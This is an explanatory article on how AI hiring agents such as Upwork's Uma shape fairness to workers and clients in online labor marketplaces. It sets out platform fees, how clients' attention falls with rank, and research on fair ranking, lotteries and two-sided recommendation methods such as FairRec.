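# Fairness to workers and clients when AI agents handle hiring in labor marketplaces

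## Hiring through a marketplace, and what AI agents do in it

An online labor marketplace is a website or app where clients find, hire and pay workers. The client is a person or firm, and the worker is usually a freelancer rather than an employee. The platform is the company that runs the marketplace, sets its rules and takes a fee. Jobs on well-known marketplaces such as Upwork, Fiverr and TaskRabbit range from an hour of furniture assembly to months of software development.

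For most of these marketplaces' history, a worker's chances depended on the platform's search results and how clients judged those results. In the past few years, platforms have added AI agents. An AI agent here is a system built on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce it) that carries out hiring tasks on someone's behalf. Agents now write job posts, choose whom to invite, and conduct and score interviews. Whether a marketplace is fair to workers and clients therefore depends partly on how these agents make choices and whom they serve.

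### How the platform earns its money

Most of a platform's income is a cut of what clients spend. In its remarks on third-quarter results, Upwork (2026) reported $914 million in "gross services volume", roughly the total that passes through the marketplace. Its revenue was $186 million, or about 20% of that volume.

Upwork charges both workers and clients. *Upwork Alternative* (Dubey, 2026) describes the fees based on Upwork's help pages, though Dubey writes for a company that sells software for building rival marketplaces. Since May 2025, workers have paid between 0 and 15 percent of each contract. Upwork sets the rate, which is locked when the worker sends a proposal or accepts an offer. Workers also spend Connects, Upwork's bidding currency, to send a proposal, typically 6 to 16 per job, even if they aren't hired. Clients pay a separate fee that varies with their plan. Upwork also sells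 subscriptions, Business Plus to clients and Freelancer Plus to workers.

A platform can only collect its fee on a contract if the contract stays on the platform. Upwork forbids clients and workers to exchange contact details or talk outside the platform before a contract starts, according to the platform database of Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that studies working conditions. A worker who breaks this rule can permanently lose their account, even if the client asked them to break it.

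### From job post to review

Upwork's guide for new clients uses the example of a dog groomer who needs a website. The groomer writes a job post with a title, the skills required, the scope, the timeline and the budget, and chooses between an hourly rate and a fixed price. Posting is free. The groomer can instead search for designers by skill, rate or location. Either way, the platform's software has to put people in some order, called the ranking.

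Proposals start to arrive within hours. The groomer reads them, looks at portfolios and past clients' feedback, and makes a shortlist of the few workers to consider seriously. The groomer then interviews them by message or video, or holds a short paid consultation. When the groomer picks someone, Upwork generates the contract. On a fixed-price job, the client funds each milestone before work on it begins, and the worker receives the money after the client approves the work or a review window closes. When the job ends, the client and worker review each other. The client's rating stays on the worker's profile and affects the worker's chances of getting future jobs.

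Fiverr and TaskRabbit shorten this sequence. On Fiverr, workers mostly list packaged services at set prices, and the client orders one. On TaskRabbit, the client describes a chore, sees a list of available people with their rates and reviews, and books one of them. In both cases the client still chooses the worker. On Uber or Deliveroo, software offers each ride or delivery to a particular driver or courier, who accepts or declines it, and the customer never compares workers. Fairness to an Uber driver therefore depends mostly on the rule the software uses to offer trips, while fairness to a web designer on Upwork depends on both the ranking and the client's judgment.

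AI agents blur the distinction between a client choosing a worker and software assigning one. A client who hires whomever the agent ranks first is, in practice, letting software assign the work, even though the website still presents the hire as the client's choice.

### The same steps with Uma

Upwork's agent, Uma, is well documented, though mostly by the company itself. It appeared in spring 2024 as a chat assistant for clients and workers. According to Meta, Upwork first aimed Uma at clients, to help them write job posts and find talent, and later extended it to workers. Upwork adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 model for Uma after off-the-shelf models had performed poorly without knowledge of the platform. *Upwork Updates Summer 2025* (Bottoms, 2025) announced that Uma, which had mainly drafted and advised, would become a "work agent" that takes action for its users.

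With Uma, the groomer types one line about the website and gets a draft job post in seconds. Upwork reports that more than 70 percent of new clients use this feature.

The next step is the shortlist. In fall 2024, Upwork promised Business Plus clients a shortlist within two business days. The current feature, Uma Recruiter, takes up to six hours. For a Business Plus client, it delivers a shortlist, invites workers who look qualified, then analyzes their responses and returns the top three to five matches. The software can pass over a worker by never sending an invitation or by leaving the worker's reply out of the final matches. Workers without an invitation can still find the post and spend Connects on a proposal, but they start at a disadvantage to people Uma has already recommended.

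Public information describes only in general terms how Uma chooses workers. Ng and Jaffe (2026), in *Upwork Updates Spring 2026*, explain that Uma looks for the most relevant workers based on the project's requirements and workers' past work. Relevance here means the system's estimate of how well a person fits a job. *GraphMatch*, a matching model that its developers evaluated on large-scale Upwork data, illustrates one way to make such an estimate. It combines text from the marketplace with a graph of interactions there, and it outperformed models that used only one of the two. Uma may not use *GraphMatch*, but any model that learns from past interactions has less information about a worker who has none.

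Clients who pay more get more of the agent's features. Ng and Jaffe announced in May 2026 that shortlisting would extend to the free Basic plan, but Upwork's guide lists the invitations and the top three to five matches only as Business Plus features. Basic users get shortlists "at times", according to Upwork's *Shortlisting*, a help page for clients. Shortlisting excludes some jobs, including private jobs and legal work. On the same page, Upwork warns that Uma Recruiter is in beta and that its results may be incomplete or inaccurate, and asks clients to check them. Clients can mark each suggested worker with a thumbs up or down, which Upwork uses to refine later recommendations. The page describes no equivalent button for workers who think they were wrongly left off a shortlist.

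To help the groomer compare candidates, Uma condenses each one's past jobs on Upwork into a short summary. It can also interview every applicant using questions the client supplies. The client then receives a video recording, a transcript, a summary and a score, which Upwork says every interview gets. Bottoms points out that this helps workers too, since a designer nine time zones away no longer has to get up at three in the morning to talk to a client. But it also means that a worker can prepare for and complete an interview that no human ever watches, and the convenience of these interviews doesn't show how much they reveal about a worker.

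When a client and worker meet on Upwork's video service, Uma uses the conversation to help draft the contract. After the hire, Uma summarizes the worker's logged hours in daily and weekly reports for Business Plus clients. If the hire goes badly, those clients can bring in a replacement and keep the project's history.

Upwork's main evidence that Uma improves matching is that high-value jobs from new clients have filled at an 8 percent higher rate since its launch. Other things on the platform changed over the same period, so this before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the rise is due to Uma. It also doesn't measure which workers filled the jobs or whether their work was any good. Eurofound reports that many users find Uma generic. Upwork's published AI principles commit the company to avoiding unintentional bias and making its AI understandable, but they don't specify how to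 measure either, so an outsider could not use them to establish that Uma had failed.

### Three kinds of agent

An agent's principal is the party it acts for. A human recruiter usually has one principal, the employer who pays the recruiter. Whom an AI agent acts for depends on who supplies it and who gives it instructions, and labor marketplaces now have three such arrangements.

Uma is a platform's agent. Upwork built it and decides what it optimizes. Uma also works for both sides of the same deal, helping the designer write a proposal and then helping the groomer evaluate proposals. It therefore has at least two principals, plus an owner with its own interests.

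A client can instead ask an outside agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to find someone. Upwork has made this easier with an app inside ChatGPT. The groomer types @Upwork in a conversation, describes the job and browses candidates without visiting Upwork's website. The assistant takes instructions from the client, but the candidates come from Upwork's search, so its ranking probably still affects whom the assistant can recommend.

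Workers' own agents are less developed. HiringCafe, a general job-search site rather than a freelance marketplace, launched one in September 2026 that searches millions of openings for job seekers. Searching is a much more limited task than negotiating a rate. On Upwork, workers can now send proposals and messages from whatever AI tools they use, so a worker's agent could do this for them.

### Agents that arrive from outside

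In March 2026, Hayden Brown, who runs Upwork, said that outside AI agents were trying to open accounts on the site and post jobs for tasks they could not do themselves (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*). Brown said the volume was small and the agents were "not very good at it" because they did not clearly understand the work they were trying to hire for.

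By November, Upwork was inviting AI agents to use its marketplace. In August it had opened a server that lets agents search for workers and draft job posts directly. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside services. Upwork told investors that the value of work started this way grew by more than 150 percent from September to October. It gave no dollar figure, and a two-month-old channel can grow that fast from a small base. The growth rate also combines work started by agents acting largely on their own with work started by people who prefer to type their requests into Claude. On the day it reported this growth, Upwork also announced a public beta of Upwork Now, which connects clients or agents with freelancers who are online and ready to start immediately.

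RentAHuman opened in February 2026 expressly so that AI agents could hire people, but humans still seem to post most of its jobs. The marketplace's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, analyzed 779 listings on the site. Of these, 676 (87 percent) were labeled "human", 72 had an agent or bot label, and 31 were labeled "other". Nobody can verify the labels from public data, and the site's founder says many of the humans who post also run or use agents, so agents could have been involved in a larger share of the listings. One job, ordered by a Hungarian artist, paid $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." Another paid €9 for walking in slow circles in front of Porto's city hall and filming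 it, with no reason given. A worker who takes such a job may not know who the client is, whether a person has read the instructions, or what the video is for.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that it would open a jobs platform the following year to match employers with people who have AI skills, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans Jobs Platform, Certification Program for AI Roles* (2025). A spokesperson suggested that it could be ready by mid-2026 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI launched its first certification courses, the training half of the plan, in December 2025. The jobs platform appears not to have opened by early December 2026, although a small or quiet release is possible. If it opens, OpenAI could run both the assistant that a client asks for advice and the marketplace that the advice draws on.

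### What each party wants from a match

The groomer wants a good website soon, within budget, and without spending a week reviewing proposals. The designer wants well-paid work, an honest job description, and a reasonable chance of being hired for the cost of applying. Upwork wants both sides to complete the contract, pay through its system, and come back. One match often satisfies all three. When the designer suits the job, the client gets a decent site and hires again, and Upwork collects a fee on both contracts.

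The groomer's and the designer's interests conflict most clearly over price. Every dollar off the designer's rate saves the groomer a dollar, and an agent that serves both may know the groomer's budget and the lowest rate the designer would accept.

In some of these markets, attention is scarcer than money, and workers' interests conflict with each other's as well as with the client's. Suppose 40 designers each spend 10 Connects to apply and the agent returns five names. This helps the groomer, who reads five profiles instead of 40, but the other 35 designers have spent 350 Connects in total on applications that perhaps only software has read. The platform has mixed incentives, because more proposals bring in more Connects but workers who keep losing will eventually stop applying.

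The platform's interests can also differ from the client's. The best choice for the groomer might be a cheap template or a cousin who builds websites, and Upwork earns no contract fee from either. It earns more from large contracts than small ones, and its executives told investors in November that the business is moving toward "higher-value, more complex work and larger clients". A new designer who needs a $200 job to earn a first review fits poorly with that plan. Because the worker's fee varies from 0 to 15 percent, Upwork can also earn different amounts from two equally good designers on the same job. Upwork says Uma's shortlists are based on relevance and doesn't mention fees, but neither the groomer nor the designers can check this from the shortlist.

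## Exposure: who gets seen by clients

Clients can't hire workers they never see, so many researchers treat exposure as what a marketplace should distribute fairly. Exposure is the share of clients' attention that a worker receives through their place in rankings and shortlists.

### How exposure depends on rank

Clients give most of their attention to the top of a list. To put numbers on this, Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give each rank a weight of 1/log₂(1 + rank), a curve that researchers commonly use to score search engines. First place has a weight of 1, second 0.63, third 0.50, fourth 0.43 and tenth 0.29. If the order varies from one search to the next, a worker's exposure is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the worker's chance of holding that rank:

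exposure = Σ (chance of rank j) × 1/log₂(1 + j)

The weights are a convention, and a platform could measure its own by reordering some results and counting clicks. Attention may fall faster down the list than the weights do. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) use a curve on which each place gets half the attention of the one above and places below fifth get none. They report that this curve closely matches earlier studies of how people read search results.

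Clients' attention can fall much faster than relevance down a list of workers. Ten workers can have nearly the same relevance score for a job, but only one can be listed first, and the attention each gets depends on their place in the list.

Suppose the dog groomer's search finds four web designers. Ana has a relevance of 0.82, Ben 0.81, Carla 0.80 and Dev 0.79. Singh and Joachims interpret such a score as the share of clients making that search who would find the person suitable, so 82 in 100 would find Ana suitable and 79 would find Dev suitable. If the platform sorts the designers by relevance, Ana gets an exposure of 1 and Dev gets 0.43. Ana gets 2.3 times Dev's exposure, though her relevance is 4 percent higher.

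Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, collected a real TaskRabbit list of ten people whose relevance scores ranged from 0.8686 down to 0.8339, again a difference of about 4 percent. With the weights above, the top person gets 3.5 times the exposure of the bottom person.

Sorting designers by relevance serves the client. A standard measure of a ranking's value to the person searching is the sum of each designer's relevance multiplied by their exposure. Sorting the four designers gives a total of 2.071, and no other order gives a higher one.

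### Rules for sharing exposure

Under proportional exposure, a worker with 4 percent more relevance gets 4 percent more exposure. Under equal exposure, everyone on the list gets the same amount. The table applies both rules to the four designers.

| Designer | Relevance | Exposure when sorted | Proportional exposure | Equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.82 | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.640 |
| Ben | 0.81 | 0.631 | 0.644 | 0.640 |
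| Carla | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.640 |
| Dev | 0.79 | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.640 |
| Value to the client | | 2.071 | 2.062 | 2.062 |

No single order of the four names produces either of the last two columns, but a randomized ranking can. For equal exposure, each designer needs a 25 percent chance of each place. For proportional exposure, the platform adjusts those chances slightly. Ana comes first in 27.1 percent of searches, Ben in 25.7 percent, Carla in 24.3 percent, and Dev in 22.9 percent. The same percentages apply to last place in reverse order, from 22.9 percent for Ana to 27.1 percent for Dev. Each designer still has a 25 percent chance of coming second and a 25 percent chance of coming third.

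If each designer's chances add up to 100 percent, and so do the chances for each place, software can always break a table like this one down into complete orders, each with its own probability, and draw one order per search. This follows from a theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann. Singh and Joachims find the best table with a linear program, a standard optimization method, that maximizes value to the client while obeying the chosen rule. They also suggest tying the draw to the client's identity, so that a client who repeats a search sees the same order.

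Proportional exposure lowers the ranking's value to the groomer by only about 0.4 percent here, because the designers are almost equally suitable. If the four scores were 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, exact proportionality would be impossible. Ana's proportional share would be 1.05, more than the 1 that a designer gets by always coming first, and Dev's would be 0.23, less than the 0.43 that a designer gets by always coming last. Equal exposure would still be possible, but it would lower the ranking's value to the groomer by about 14 percent, because unsuitable designers would come first half the time.

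Platforms can also apply these rules to groups. Singh and Joachims give an example with six applicants, in which three men have scores of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 and three women have 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. When the applicants are ranked by score, the men's exposure averages 0.71 and the women's 0.39. Requiring equal averages lowers the ranking's value by 0.4 percent. But this rule ignores relevance, so it would produce the same ranking if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. A group version of the proportional rule avoids that problem. Neither group rule protects individuals within a group, since one woman could receive most of the women's exposure.

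Biega and colleagues apply the proportional rule to individuals and balance exposure over many rankings. For each worker, their method tracks the attention received so far and the attention that the worker's relevance would have justified. Before each new search, it reorders the list to reduce the total gap between the two while keeping the ranking's quality at or above a set minimum. For example, with four equally relevant designers and four searches, each designer holds each place once.

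In simulations with Airbnb listings, this method worked well where many listings had nearly equal ratings, but it could take a long time. When only the top result got any attention, the total gap returned close to zero about once every n searches, where n was the number of listings. Boston had 3,944 listings. A freelancer on a list that long could run out of money before reaching the top. In another test, relevance dropped exponentially from one rank to the next, and the method could not reorder anything unless the quality floor was below half of the original quality.

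### When an agent cuts the list

On a ranked page, even the tenth designer gets some exposure, but a shortlist gives none to anyone below the cut. In the earlier example, 40 designers apply for the groomer's job and the agent returns five names. On a full page, the fifth designer would have an exposure weight of 0.39 and the sixth 0.36. With the shortlist, the sixth designer's weight is zero, even if their relevance is only 0.01 lower than the fifth's.

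An agent that picks one person gives that person all the exposure, so Ana gets every job of this kind and Ben, Carla and Dev get none. Sharing exposure also becomes worse for the client, who can no longer find Ana lower down a list. If the agent instead drew one name at random, with chances proportional to relevance, the expected relevance of the person chosen would fall by 1.8 percent with the four close scores. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, it would fall by 20 percent. Proportional exposure is possible in this second case, though it was not on the full list, but few clients would accept such a large drop in relevance.

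Some common fairness measures also handle cut-offs badly. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) identifies measures that credit exposure to items below the cut-off, which nobody saw. An auditor who used one on Uma's shortlists could wrongly conclude that the sixth designer was getting fair exposure. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) combines measures better suited to shortlists. One counts how many of the same people stay in the top places when an auditor changes demographic details in the applications.

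Outside agents make it harder to decide which list to measure. Most research on exposure starts from a fixed set of candidates, but *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) points out that agents with web search put together their own. If the groomer's assistant searches only one marketplace, a designer who sells through another gets no exposure, however fairly the first ranks its own workers.

Gong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Breaking User-Centric Agency*, argue that most agent-based recommenders make this concentration worse because they treat exposure as a by-product of relevance. They propose that a language model write a pitch for each item, tailored to the user, and that the platform then reorder the results to balance relevance against exposure. For items with no exposure in the training data, the pitches raised the share of top-ranked exposure by 43.6 percent. The tests used public recommendation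 datasets, so they don't show whether pitches would help a new freelancer as much when all the competing freelancers have pitches too.

### Lotteries and rotation

The main remedy for an all-or-nothing shortlist cutoff is to make it partly random. If eight designers are too closely matched to rank and the shortlist has five places, a lottery gives each of them a five-in-eight chance. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) proposes that equally relevant items should have equal expected exposure, and notes that a fixed ranking always violates this principle.

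One argument for lotteries, from Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, is that a platform never observes merit directly. It sees ratings, reviews and past jobs, and an average of 3.9 stars from ten reviews is only weak evidence that someone is better than a person with 3.8. The paper's rule is that a worker's chance of a place in the top k should match the probability that they belong there. If the evidence gives Dev a 20 percent chance of being the best of the four designers, Dev should come first in at least 20 percent of rankings. A platform can also adopt a weaker version that guarantees, say, half that chance. The researchers tested the approach in a paper recommender at a 2020 conference and on movie ratings, and found that high levels of fairness made the rankings only slightly less useful to users.

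Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, rely on the philosopher John Broome's theory of claims. A person has a claim to a good if fairness is a reason for them to have it, and claims can come from merit, need or desert. Broome holds that a slightly stronger claim shouldn't cancel a slightly weaker one, so each person should get a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. With one job to fill, Ana would get a 25.5 percent chance and Dev 24.5 percent.

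If the platform knew for certain that Ana was better than Dev, Singh and colleagues would let it put Ana first every time, while Jain and colleagues would still give Dev a chance. Singh and colleagues' argument from uncertainty is easier to defend to a client, since no platform can measure a designer's suitability to within 0.01. Jain and colleagues' argument from claims requires that Dev be owed a chance at the groomer's money. It is hard to accept that the groomer owes Dev this chance, but more plausible that a platform that charges Dev for each proposal does. Jain and colleagues add that when many clients use the same software, lotteries keep the same person from losing everywhere.

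A badly designed lottery can still let tiny score differences decide who gets seen. Some science funders accept every proposal above a high threshold, reject every one below a low threshold, and draw lots for the rest. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) shows that this design is unstable, because a tiny change in a score near either threshold can move someone from the lottery to certain acceptance or rejection. For a shortlist, it would be better if a designer's chance of selection rose gradually with their score.

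Drawing lots also doesn't guarantee that any individual gets a turn. A designer with a one-in-four chance at each of five jobs has a 24 percent chance of getting none of them. Rotation avoids this by moving people who missed out to the front of later lists, but someone has to keep track of them. A platform that handles thousands of searches can do that, while a client's own agent, which may hire one designer a year, can only draw lots. Under either method, designers can cheat by creating a second profile to get an extra chance. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) warns that duplicate profiles could turn a fairness rule into a source of unfairness.

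A designed lottery is fairer than relying on the inconsistency of language models. The models in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) favored whichever strong résumé they read last, so a worker's chances depended on the order of the files. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends that when an agent can't separate the candidates, it should show a tie, ask for more information or leave the decision to a person. The groomer might then see eight names marked as equally suitable. The software would still have to shuffle them, because the groomer will probably pay most attention to the first name.

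### Does relevance measure what workers deserve?

Proportional exposure is only as fair as the scores behind it. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, argue that researchers have used relevance as a stand-in for worth mainly because it was convenient. Search engineers developed it to put useful results first, which only requires the scores to be in the right order. Proportional exposure also requires a score of 0.8 to represent twice as much worth as 0.4.

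Balagopalan and colleagues list five conditions a score should meet: credibility, consistency, stability, comparability and availability. They simulated a system that infers relevance from clicks, a common method, and found that it could fail on availability and comparability. People mostly click on results near the top, so the system learns little about anyone lower down and can't compare them accurately with those above.

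A score can also reflect the prejudice of the people who produced it. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the women's slightly lower relevance in their example could come from 3 percent of employers being biased against women. A ranking that gave exposure in exact proportion to those scores would satisfy the rule but pass on the bias.

Even with perfect relevance scores, it is hard to justify making exposure proportional to relevance. In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) find that nobody has given a principled reason for using relevance rather than, say, its square. They also show that the proportional rule can hurt the person it is meant to help. For example, two clients might each see only one name. Eli's relevance is 0.8 to the first client and 0.5 to the second, and Fay's is 0.3 and 0.4. Their totals are 1.3 and 0.7, so the rule gives Fay 0.7 of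 the two top places. Under that rule, the best arrangement for the clients shows Fay only to the second client, so Fay can expect 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 successful matches. Tossing a coin for each client would give Fay 0.35.

The exposure formula also treats every client's attention as equally valuable. Saito and Joachims point out that a platform could give men and women the same exposure while showing men to clients with well-paid jobs and women to clients with badly paid ones. The value of exposure also depends on timing, since first place on a job post is worth a lot while the client is reading proposals and nothing after the client has hired someone.

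### Exposure and hiring

Sühr and colleagues tested whether fairer rankings change whom people choose. They selected three lists of ten TaskRabbit workers, each with seven men and three women. Most of the women were in the bottom half, so a fairer ranking could move them up. They replaced the workers' names with common white American ones and showed only the number of completed tasks, the share of positive reviews and a reliability score.

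The 1,079 participants, recruited on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, acted as employers. Each saw all three lists, for moving, event staffing and shopping jobs, and chose four people from each in order of preference. Some saw the lists in TaskRabbit's order, some in random order, and others in the order produced by a fair-ranking algorithm, which put the women second, fourth and sixth. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to women, who made up 30 percent of every list.

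| Job | First choice, TaskRabbit order | First choice, random order | First choice, fair order | All four choices, TaskRabbit order | All four choices, fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 32.9 |

Exposure clearly affects the first choice, the only one that matters when a client needs one person. For moving jobs, the fair order nearly tripled women's share of first choices. Shuffling the list achieved at least half of the improvement in each kind of job. Across all four choices, the gains were much smaller, from 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

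In an exploratory analysis, the effect also depended on the workers' records. On one list, the men had completed far more tasks than the women, and the fair order raised the women's share of the four choices for moving jobs only from 16.5 to 18.4 percent. On another list, where the women's records were at least as good as the men's, participants already chose the women often and the fair order made little difference.

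The fair order helped most on the list where nobody had completed more than two tasks. It moved the women from the last three places to second, fourth and sixth, which by the formula raises their share of exposure from 20 to 31 percent. Their share of choices for moving jobs rose from 11.9 to 21.6 percent, still well below their share of exposure. On this list, the shortfall probably had more to do with their records than with prejudice against women, because when the researchers swapped the genders, three men in the same places with the same records got 21.2 percent. Across all the lists, however, participants chose fewer women for moving jobs than for event staffing, an average of 1.06 out of four compared with 1.24.

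These participants were not spending their own money or hiring for a job they needed done. The instructions also told them that the algorithm had more information than they did, which probably made them trust its order more. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) provides some evidence from real recruiters that being seen and being contacted go together. It followed recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job site, and measured gender fairness separately among the candidates they viewed, clicked on and contacted. When the recruiters searched without AI recommendations, the three measures were strongly correlated (0.79 to 0.89). This is consistent with fairer exposure leading to fairer contact, but a recruiter's own preferences could also drive all three.

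### Losing exposure overnight

A worker who does nothing differently can also lose exposure when the platform updates its software. Patro, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Fairness in Two-Sided Market Platforms*, simulated three typical updates with data from Amazon's grocery section and Google's listings of New York businesses. They replaced the recommendation model, trained it on an extra year of ratings, or added the customer's location. Depending on the update, exposure changed by more than 100 percent for between 69 and 99 percent of items.

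The researchers count gains and losses together, and an item can't lose more than 100 percent of its exposure, so these figures measure change in exposure rather than the number of items that lost it. The researchers also assumed in their simulation that customers pay equal attention to every recommended item. Still, a change that improves the average match could ruin a freelancer who relies on steady invitations to pay rent.

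Patro, Chakraborty and colleagues propose phasing in updates by moving exposure part of the way toward its new distribution at each step, while guaranteeing every customer a minimum quality of recommendations. They reject the simpler method of switching over one group of customers at a time because the customers who switch last would get worse results for longer.

Gradual change gives workers time to adjust, but it also prolongs whatever was wrong with the old ranking. A new designer whom the previous system ranked low has no reason to want a slow transition. Some changes are also hard to phase in. When a client switches from reading every proposal to relying on an agent's shortlist, everyone below the cut loses exposure to that client at once.

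## Being fair to workers and clients at the same time

A rule that moves new designers up the list will show some clients less suitable designers. Unless the rule spreads these designers across clients, the same few clients could see most of them. Researchers therefore combine a minimum for each worker with a limit on how badly any client can fare.

### Protecting the worst-off client

Clients can reasonably expect good matches, and they can expect a platform not to serve them much worse than other clients. To measure this, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, give each client a utility, a number for how much the client gets out of the matching. In the simplest case, each client sees one name, which the platform may draw at random:

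client's utility = expected relevance of the name shown ÷ relevance of the best name for that client

A client who always sees the best available person has a utility of 1. Because utility is calculated by dividing by the best available relevance, a client with an unusual job that nobody fits well doesn't count as badly treated if the platform shows them the best people available.

The standard rule is then:

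maximize the lowest utility of any client, provided that each worker's exposure ≥ γ × the highest minimum exposure attainable

The highest attainable minimum exposure is what the least visible worker would get if the platform's only goal were to raise that worker's exposure. The platform chooses γ (gamma), which ranges from 0, where workers have no guarantee, to 1, where the guarantee is as high as possible. *Equity by Design* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) states the rule in terms of exposure, as here, while Greenwood and colleagues apply the minimum to a worker's expected matches.

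Suppose the platform shows the dog groomer and a café owner one designer each, either Gus or Hana. With two places to fill, the highest minimum exposure is one place per designer. If Gus suits the groomer best and Hana suits the café owner best, the platform can give each designer a place while showing each client their best match.

If both clients prefer Gus, with a relevance of 0.9 against Hana's 0.3, the guarantee has a cost.

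| γ | Hana's exposure | Chance that each client sees Hana | Each client's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.67 |

The platform could also give Hana a full place by always showing Hana to the café owner. The clients' average utility would still be 0.67, but the groomer would have 1 and the café owner 0.33. Maximizing the lowest utility rules this out and makes the clients share the loss.

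Greenwood and colleagues prove a general version of this for two groups of clients with exactly opposite preferences. The worst-off client loses least when the groups are the same size, and loses more as the sizes become more unequal. In a prototype that recommended scientific preprints to researchers, groups with more similar tastes also faced a steeper trade-off.

Greenwood and colleagues also find a risk for clients whose preferences the platform doesn't know. Suppose half the clients rate Gus at 0.9 and Hana at 0.1, the other half give the opposite ratings, and everyone rates a third designer, Ivo, at 0.4. If the platform assumes that a new client has average tastes, it will estimate 0.5 for Gus, 0.5 for Hana and 0.4 for Ivo. Showing Ivo then appears to reduce relevance for the new client by 20 percent from the best available, compared with 56 percent for a client the platform knows.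 This gives the platform a reason to show Ivo mostly to new clients, although their tastes are probably as strong as everyone else's. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this can happen in the worst case, even when the rule protects the worst-off client. In the preprint data, however, guarantees did not increase the average loss from poor estimates.

The researchers assume in their model that both sides gain equally from a match. In hiring, a job that suits the client may pay the worker badly, and the researchers expect fairness to involve a larger trade-off when the two sides' interests differ.

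### FairRec: a minimum for workers and similar lists for clients

Solving this kind of problem exactly takes too long on a large platform. *Toward Fair Recommendation in Two-sided Platforms* (Biswas, Patro and colleagues, 2021) introduces a faster method, FairRec, which aims to give every worker a minimum number of appearances while ensuring that no client's list is much worse than another's.

Suppose 100 clients each see a list of five workers, and 40 workers are available. The lists have 500 places in total, or 12.5 per worker, so the platform could guarantee each worker at most 12. The platform can guarantee a fraction α (alpha) of the average. If α is 0.5, each worker gets at least six places.

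With α at 1, FairRec starts by giving each worker 12 tickets. The clients then take turns. At each turn, the software adds the most relevant worker who still has a ticket and isn't already on that client's list. Once the tickets run out, the software fills the remaining 20 places with whoever suits each client best.

Taking turns gives clients a guarantee called envy-freeness up to one item. A client may prefer another client's list to their own, but removing one particular name from that list would end the preference. The groomer never envies a client who picks later, because the groomer chooses before that client in every round. The groomer may envy a client who picks earlier, but not once that client's first pick is removed, because the groomer always chooses before that client's next pick.

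Some workers may get fewer than the minimum number of appearances, because the ticket phase can end early if every worker who still has tickets is already on the next client's list. Biswas and colleagues prove that every worker gets at least one appearance and that the share of workers who get the full minimum is at least 1 − (minimum number of appearances)/(number of clients + 1). In this example, that share is 1 − 12/101, or 88 percent, so at least 36 of the 40 workers get their 12 appearances.

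The researchers tested FairRec on Google's listings of New York businesses and on music data from Last.fm. With ordinary lists of the 20 most relevant results, the least visible half of businesses or artists got between 5 and 32 percent of all exposure, depending on the data and the scoring method. FairRec gave almost all businesses and artists the minimum exposure and kept users' lists nearly as relevant. It did this by shifting exposure from the most popular businesses and artists to the rest. The average loss was up to 20 percent, without subtracting others' gains.

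Biswas and colleagues compare their guarantee to a minimum wage, which prevents very low pay without making pay equal. They don't tie exposure to relevance, because relevance scores may already favor popular people. But then a designer whom no client should hire gets the same minimum exposure as a good one, so a platform would need to screen workers first. FairRec also counts every appearance equally, regardless of rank. Under commonly used rank weights, 12 appearances in fifth place are worth only 4.6 in first.

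FairRec also has to control every client's list. If half of the 100 clients use outside agents that make their own shortlists, the platform has only 250 places left to share, and the highest guarantee it can make falls from 12 to 6.

### Longer lists cost more

When each client sees only one worker, a guarantee for workers often leaves clients almost as well off, because the platform can usually find some clients who like each worker nearly as much as their favorite. To see whether this holds for longer lists, Seputis and colleagues tested lists of one, five and ten items on movie ratings, Amazon reviews and a synthetic dataset.

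With one item per list, users' average utility barely changed as γ rose from 0 to 1. With ten items, it fell by 15 to 25 percent at γ = 1, depending on the dataset. A longer list already includes items that the user likes less, and each place used to meet the guarantee adds to the loss. The researchers expect the loss to be largest when many users want the same few items. This is probably common in hiring, where most clients want someone with excellent reviews.

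These figures may overstate the loss to a client who is hiring one person. The researchers add up the relevance of everything on the list, which makes sense for a page of movies. Suppose the groomer's shortlist has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Replacing the last designer with one who scores 0.3 lowers the total by 10 percent, but the groomer can still hire the best person. Because the groomer is hiring only one designer, fifth place may also do little for the person who gets it.

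Seputis and colleagues also looked for groups of users that the system served badly. Whether it maximized average utility or the lowest individual utility, disadvantaged groups still got lists 20 to 40 percent less relevant than advantaged groups did. Minimizing losses in the worst-served groups narrowed the gap with little harm to the others. A marketplace could use the same method to check whether clients with small budgets or uncommon languages get worse shortlists.

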